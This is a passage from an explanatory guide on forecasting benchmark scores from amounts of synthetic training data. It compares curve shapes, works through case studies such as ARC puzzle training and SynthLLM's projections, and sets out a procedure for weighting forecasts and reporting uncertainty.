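Replotting can still mislead because other things may change as a dataset grows, so an experiment gives stronger evidence. The developer replaces a dataset's repeated examples with new ones and trains on both versions for the same number of steps. Deleting the repeats without replacing them would also shrink the dataset, and the comparison would then mix the effect of repetition with the effect of size. Ideally, the new examples should match the ones they replace in difficulty and length.

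If repetition causes the flattening, the version without repeats should score higher, and its lead should grow with dataset size, since larger random datasets contain a larger share of repeats. An equal lead at every size would suggest instead that the replacements are better examples. No lead would mean that the repeats were harmless, or that learning the material required them.

Changing the generator while keeping the dataset the same size is easier, but the result is harder to interpret because a stronger generator may both produce more distinct items and write clearer, more accurate solutions. Counting the distinct items from each generator helps separate the two explanations. If training on the new generator's data gives a higher score with the same number of distinct items, the gain comes from something other than variety.

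The following table matches the possible results to their most likely explanations.

| Observation | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Over a hundredfold range, the middle score lies near the straight line between the ends, and the linear forecast wins at the largest size | Growth is linear over that range |
| The score has made about half its rise at the geometric midpoint, and the log-linear forecast wins | Growth is log-linear over that range |
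| The forecasts' errors differ by less than repeated training runs do | The shape is undetermined, and a wider range will help most |
| The curve changes shape when training steps are fixed instead of passes | The amount of training accounts for part of the shape |
| The score is bent against examples but straight against distinct items | Repetition is the likely cause |
| The score is bent against both | Later items are worth less, or the test bends the curve |
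| New items keep arriving, but the score is flat | The new items are wrong, irrelevant or already known to the model, or the model or test has reached its limit |
| New items become rare, but the score keeps rising steadily | The model needs several exposures to each item, or the count misses useful differences |
| Replacing repeats with new items raises the score, and more so in larger datasets | Repetition is confirmed as a cause |

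## How should a forecaster extrapolate before the curve saturates?

In *Iteration 15. Study how well this method scales with data* (2024), Guillermo Barbadillo estimated how much more training data he needed for ARC Prize 2024, a contest built on the ARC grid puzzles in which a score of 85% would have earned $500,000. He trained a model on all of his puzzles and on subsets of between 10% and 80%, with the same number of training steps each time, and accuracy seemed to grow linearly with the number of puzzles. Extending the line from 2.8% at 700 puzzles, he projected 40% at 10,000 and 85% at 21,250. He thought it "unlikely" that the trend would continue forever, and concluded only that more puzzles of the same quality would very probably help.

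He was right to be cautious, because scores this low cannot reveal a bend. The S-curve n/(n + c) passes through the same point, 2.8% at 700 puzzles, if c is 24,300. So does a version that levels off at 50%, if c is 11,800.

| Training puzzles | Straight line | S-curve, ceiling 100% | S-curve, ceiling 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 1.40% | 1.42% | 1.44% |
| 700 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 29% | 23% |
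| 21,250 | 85% | 47% | 32% |
| Needed for 85% | 21,250 | about 138,000 | never reached |

Up to 700 puzzles, the three forecasts stay within 0.05 points of one another, which is far too little for any test to detect.

### More puzzles and a different method

Two months later, Barbadillo downloaded 400,000 synthetic ARC puzzles released by Li and colleagues, about 19 times the number at which his line reached 85%. In *Iteration 48. More External data* (2024), he compares several mixtures of these and his original puzzles, training for 40,000 steps on each. Accuracy was 12.8% with the original puzzles alone, 13.3% when synthetic puzzles made up half or two-thirds of the training, and 9.2% with synthetic puzzles alone.

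This was only an indirect test of the line, because his method had changed since September. He had started creating new puzzles by transforming old ones, and training the model to invent starting grids as well as solve puzzles. He lists about 1,420 original puzzles in *Solution Summary*, and at that size the line gives 5.7%, less than half of what he measured. The number of steps was also fixed, so every synthetic puzzle replaced practice on an original one. Still, if the synthetic puzzles had been nearly as useful as the originals, so many of them should have added more than half a point. Barbadillo guesses that they contained too little that was new. He also mentions that his model had half a billion parameters, while the one Li and colleagues used had 8 billion.

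He finished third in the contest with a score of 40. Much of that score came from fine-tuning the model on each test puzzle's examples just before solving it, which increased the number of puzzles one of his models solved from 11 to 33.

*Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge* (Barbadillo, 2025) describes a more extreme case. Barbadillo wrote 32 programs that could generate any number of puzzles, but models trained on the output solved no real ARC puzzles. He concluded that "infinite synthetic data is not enough if the diversity of the data is low." He then switched to Li and colleagues' program-writing model, and he believed the hundreds of thousands of puzzles it was trained on were diverse enough to overcome the problem. The same puzzles had barely helped the smaller model he used in 2024.

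### A forecast from 4.5 billion tokens to 4 trillion

*Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (Qin, Dong and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the most ambitious forecasts for synthetic data. The researchers used SynthLLM, Microsoft's system for turning web documents into questions, to write mathematics questions from about 520,000 documents. Some questions came straight from one document, while others recombined concepts from one or more documents. A second model wrote the answers. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on between 100,000 and 7.4 million of these examples and measured the error rate on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

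They describe the results with a formula called the rectified scaling law:

error = E + B/(D_l + D^β).

D is the number of synthetic tokens, E is the error that remains however much data the developer adds, and B and β determine how fast the rest of the error falls. D_l represents what the model had already learned about the subject before this training. An ordinary power law omits D_l, so its error becomes infinite as D approaches zero. Adding D_l makes the error start at E + B/D_l, fall slowly while D^β is small compared with D_l, and then follow a power law. The ordinary power law fitted the 3-billion-parameter model's results poorly, and Qin and colleagues suspect this is because the model could already solve some of the problems.

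To check the formula, they fitted it to smaller datasets and forecast the error rate at 7.4 million examples, or 4.5 billion tokens. The measured error rates were 40.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 28.7% for the 8-billion one, and they call the forecasts accurate. Their projections for larger datasets imply that the formula gives about 42% and 31% at that size, so it seems to have overestimated both error rates by about two points. The test was also fairly easy, since the largest dataset was only 2.3 times the size of the next one.

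The projections go much further.

| Synthetic tokens | Multiple of the largest dataset tested | 3-billion model | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 billion (measured) | 1 | 60.0% | 71.3% |
| 10 billion | 2.2 | 64.6% | 73.2% |
| 50 billion | 11 | 74.7% | 78.6% |
| 300 billion | 67 | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| 1 trillion | 222 | 83.1% | 82.6% |
| 4 trillion | 889 | 84.4% | 83.2% |

Qin and colleagues conclude that improvement slows after about 300 billion tokens. Microsoft Research's *SynthLLM* page lists this as a key finding, but nobody trained a model on close to that many tokens. In the last two rows, the smaller model overtakes the larger one, which is hard to believe when both learn from the same data. This suggests that the experiments did not determine the ceilings.

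The projection also assumes that the source will not run out. At about 600 tokens per example, 300 billion tokens would require about 950 questions from each document. The closest test used 2,000 documents and up to 150 questions from each. At 150 questions, scores were still rising when the generator recombined concepts, but rewording existing questions or adding personas had stopped helping. This is encouraging for the method, but the projection requires more than six times as many questions per document as the test used.

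### Good fits that forecast badly

A curve can fit early scores closely and still forecast later ones badly. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) fitted S-curves to the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, on ten benchmarks over the first 80,000 steps of its pretraining. They plotted accuracy against the logarithm of training steps and extended each curve to 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. On HellaSwag, the curve fitted the early scores well but overshot the final one by 10.5 percentage points. The forecasts missed by an average of 5.5 points across the ten benchmarks, with misses ranging from almost nothing on one science test to 12.9 points on CommonsenseQA, so a good forecast on one benchmark is little evidence that the forecast on another will be good.

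Patel and colleagues got better forecasts by giving the model worked solutions and recording, for example, how often the correct next token was among its top five guesses. Such measures change smoothly even when the model's own answers are mostly wrong. Forecasts based on them missed by 2.4 points on average. However, they chose the measure for each benchmark from 80 candidates and tested the method on only one model's pretraining.

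A formula that levels off can also forecast badly if the data have not begun to level off. Rovai (2026), in *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery*, studied programs that propose rules for rewriting expressions, test them on random inputs and keep the valid ones. The number of rules grows over time, much as the number of distinct items in a dataset does. He compared a power law without a ceiling, in which the number of rules at time t is proportional to t^b, with a version that saturates. He fitted both to the first 100 rounds of five runs and forecast the next 400. The power law's errors were smaller in every run, by a factor of between 1.8 and 22. Yet when both were fitted to all 500 rounds, the saturating version fitted every run better. Rovai's explanation is that the runs had barely reached saturation, if at all, so the early fits set the extra constant to match minor curvature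 and put the plateau too soon.

He also tried the two formulas on the growth of two real libraries of computer-checked mathematics. For mathlib4, where growth had visibly slowed, the saturating formula's forecast error was about a seventh of the power law's. For the older mathcomp library, the power law's error was 67 times smaller than the saturating formula's. These are counts of rules, files and software changes, but a forecaster of benchmark scores has the same problem. Even though a ceiling certainly exists, a formula that includes one can give the worse forecast if the measurements contain no information about where it is.

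Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested how far ahead a forecaster can reliably extrapolate. They used Pythia, a family of models whose training compute spans a factor of about 100,000. They repeatedly left out the larger models, fitted a formula to the rest and forecast the largest model's performance on GSM8K. The forecasts became reliable only when the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the largest model's compute. With only smaller models, the fitted constants changed considerably from one fit to the next.

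Even the reliable forecasts had errors of about 10% in the negative logarithm of the success rate. If the true score is 5%, the forecast could be anywhere from 3.7% to 6.7%. The hundredfold limit comes from one family of models in which size and data grew together, so it doesn't establish a limit for synthetic data. But it is a reason for caution about SynthLLM's projection to 4 trillion tokens, which is almost 900 times beyond the measured range.

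### Scores that are still near zero

Extrapolation is hardest when small training runs score near zero, because many different curves fit those scores. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), an S-curve fitted to the AIME scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter version, which scored 12%.

Their remedy is to make the benchmark easier by a controlled amount. They show the model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some of the words hidden. The hint level H runs from 0 for no help to 1 for the full solution, with the answer itself removed in the first method. They then fit one formula to all the scores, hinted and unhinted:

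score = the larger of F and L + (A − L)/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = β_1·C + β_2·H + β_3.

C is the logarithm of the model's size or training compute. A and L are the upper and lower limits of the S-curve, and F is a minimum score. Help (H) and scale (C) enter z in the same way, so scores with hints help predict how larger models will score without hints. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

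The average of the two hint-based forecasts from the same two Qwen2.5 models missed by 3 points instead of 88. Across GSM8K, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, another difficult test, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. A third version lets a stronger model influence each word. Its forecast was within 3 points of the GSM8K score of a model with a thousand times the compute of the largest one in the fit, well beyond the hundredfold limit found with Pythia. This accuracy depended on repeated training runs, though. With one run per model size, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

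A developer of synthetic data could use the number of training examples in place of model size. Nobody has tested that version, and it might fail if training on the synthetic data mainly teaches the model to use hints better.

### A forecasting procedure

A forecaster should first fit several curve shapes and test each against the score at the largest dataset size available. Suppose a developer has these scores, each with a standard error of one point: 16.0% at 1,000 examples, 20.0% at 3,000, 23.6% at 9,000, 26.8% at 27,000 and 30.2% at 81,000. The developer fits each shape to the first four scores, forecasts the fifth, then refits to all five and forecasts further ahead. The table includes the power-law approach to a ceiling twice because the ceiling is uncertain.

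| Shape | Forecast at 81,000 (measured: 30.2%) | Weight | Forecast at 810,000 | Forecast at 8.1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 46.6% | 0% | – | – |
| Log-linear | 30.6% | 35% | 37.7% | 45.1% |
| Power-law approach, ceiling 95% | 30.2% | 38% | 36.5% | 42.2% |
| Power-law approach, ceiling 45% | 29.4% | 27% | 34.3% | 37.5% |

The linear forecast is far off, but the other three are within a point of the measured score, much like the forecasts for Guo and colleagues' largest datasets. The developer should not choose one of them just because it came closest.

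A more complicated formula is worth using only if it does better in this test. Krajewski and colleagues compared their formula with a more flexible one whose slope can change. Both missed by less than 3 points on average, but the simpler one did slightly better and was generally steadier when they moved the boundary between the runs they fitted and the runs they forecast. Extra constants do sometimes help. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) describes the same kind of test for models that connect images with text, where a formula that levels off for both very small and very large runs did best.

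It also helps to check whether the errors are systematic or random. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep learning, recommends this because systematic errors can mean that the trend has changed or that the mixture of data matters. If a formula is too high at both ends and too low in the middle, it has the wrong curvature, even if every error is small. Averaging over many tasks makes such patterns easier to see. *EdgeBench* (2026) tracks how AI agents improve over hours of work in 134 environments, and its fit became steadily more precise as the researchers averaged over more tasks. Their S-curve, fitted to the first 6.5 hours, predicted the rest of a 12-hour run to within a point, but the full run was less than twice as long as the fitted period.

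The second step is to set limits on the ceiling with evidence from outside the curve. The same textbook warns that an error in the assumed ceiling distorts the exponent. In the example, the same scores give a fitted exponent of 0.15 with a ceiling of 45% and 0.04 with a ceiling of 95%. Errors in the answer key give an upper limit, taken here as 95%. A lower limit could come from a model of the same size that has already scored 45% after training on better data of the same kind. That score shows what the model can reach, though the present source may have a lower ceiling. If the generator is running out of new items, the low ceiling deserves more weight.

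The third step is to weight the shapes. The weights in the table are proportional to

e^(−(miss/σ)²/2),

where σ is the standard error of one point. A shape that misses by one standard error gets 61% of the weight of a perfect forecast, and one that misses by three gets about 1%. The weighted average is 36% at 810,000 examples and 42% at 8.1 million. These weights rest on a single forecast, so the developer should avoid giving any plausible shape a weight of zero because of one near miss.

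The last step is to report a range that includes both the noise in the scores and the disagreement between curve shapes. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that the effect of an error in the exponent grows with the logarithm of the distance from the data, and that estimating the limit adds more uncertainty. In the example, noise in the five scores gives the log-linear forecast a standard error of about 1.4 points at ten times the data and 2.0 points at a hundred times. The curve shapes disagree by more, 3.4 and 7.6 points. Extending the range between their forecasts by one standard error at each end gives about 33% to 39% for 810,000 examples and 35% to 47% for 8.1 million. A forecaster who reported only the log-linear forecast and its standard error would have been far too confident.

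### From amounts of data to dates

The curve relates scores to data, so forecasting when a model will reach a given score also requires an assumption about how quickly the data will grow. If the dataset grows tenfold a year and each tenfold increase adds 6 points, the score rises by 6 points a year, so growth that is logarithmic in data is linear in time. If the score is instead proportional to the amount of data, a model that scores 1% this year scores 10% next year and reaches the ceiling the year after.

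A benchmark score that grows logarithmically with data will still rise steadily from year to year if developers multiply the dataset by ten each year, so a steady rise doesn't show that growth is linear in the data. On a curve that gains about 6 points per tenfold increase in data, doubling the dataset every year adds 1.8 points a year. If the developer instead adds the same number of examples every year, the second year's batch adds 1.8 points but the tenth year's adds only about 0.3.

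If data grows quickly, even a large error in estimating how much is needed may shift the forecast date only modestly. Reaching 85% requires about 30 times Barbadillo's 700 puzzles on his straight line, and about 197 times on the S-curve with a ceiling of 100%. If data grows tenfold a year, a developer would reach those amounts after 1.5 and 2.3 years, so a sixfold difference in data changes the date by about ten months. Log-linear growth of 6 points per tenfold increase in data would take almost 14 years to reach 85%. The choice between a straight line and an S-curve therefore affects the date much less than whether growth is log-linear. But data cannot grow tenfold every year for long, because the developer has to pay to generate it and train on it.

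### Forecasting a recipe or a benchmark

All of these calculations assume a fixed recipe, meaning the same source, model and training method. The best score on a benchmark can come from any recipe and can therefore rise much further, as it did on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to the original ARC test. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues' paper *ARC-AGI-2*. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, cited the result to argue that progress on such problems was slow or non-existent. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had scored above 90%, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% in November 2026, according to a statement from ARC Prize, which runs the test, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz.

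A curve of scores against synthetic data could not have predicted this, because developers changed much more than the amount of data. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports one change that involved no training. The company Poetiq put Google's Gemini 3 Pro inside a program that repeatedly checks and improves its answers, which raised the score from 31% to 54% and the cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. In the contest for smaller systems, the winning team scored 24% using a lot of synthetic data, but it also trained its model on each test puzzle.

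*ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues, 2026) documents each change made to one entry in that contest. The team generated more than 2.3 million synthetic puzzles, and its score rose from 3.75% to 27.08% over seven stages. Tuning the first model raised the score to 5.00%, and switching to another kind of model raised it to 7.08%. The team then noticed that it had been running the system on only half of the test puzzles, and correcting this raised the score to 12.08%. Much longer training brought it to 19.86%, presenting the grids in different reading orders to 25.00%, and training on several related tasks to 27.08%. Because the model, training and evaluation changed between stages, a curve fitted to these seven scores can't be used to forecast the gain from another million puzzles.

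The forecast for an existing recipe is best treated as a lower bound on future benchmark scores, since developers can keep using that recipe if they find nothing better. Forecasting the scores themselves also requires estimating how often developers will find a better method and how much it will add. Past gains from new methods are a better guide to this than the slope of any data curve.

### When the source changes

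A forecaster needs a new curve for each new generator or set of seeds. Rovai tested whether growth rates carry over between settings by training a statistical model on his results for arithmetic and logic, then using it to predict growth rates for programs that handle lists. The model's predictions were less accurate than guessing the average growth rate.

The developer should train on the new data alone at three or more sizes, including at least one that matches the size of an old dataset, and keep the model, the training method and the test the same. If the new scores are higher than the old ones by the same amount at every size, the old slope still applies. In the worked example, tripling the data adds about 3.5 points, so if data from a new generator scores 3.5 points higher at every size, each new example is worth about three old ones. If the dataset grows tenfold a year, every date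 on a log-linear forecast then moves just under six months earlier.

If the gap widens as the datasets grow, as it did between Guo and colleagues' stronger and weaker generators, the slope or the ceiling has changed as well. The developer then has to fit the new curve from scratch, and the old slope is only a rough guess until there are enough points to test it. Any ceiling estimated from the old source no longer applies, although limits that come from the test, such as wrong answer keys, remain.
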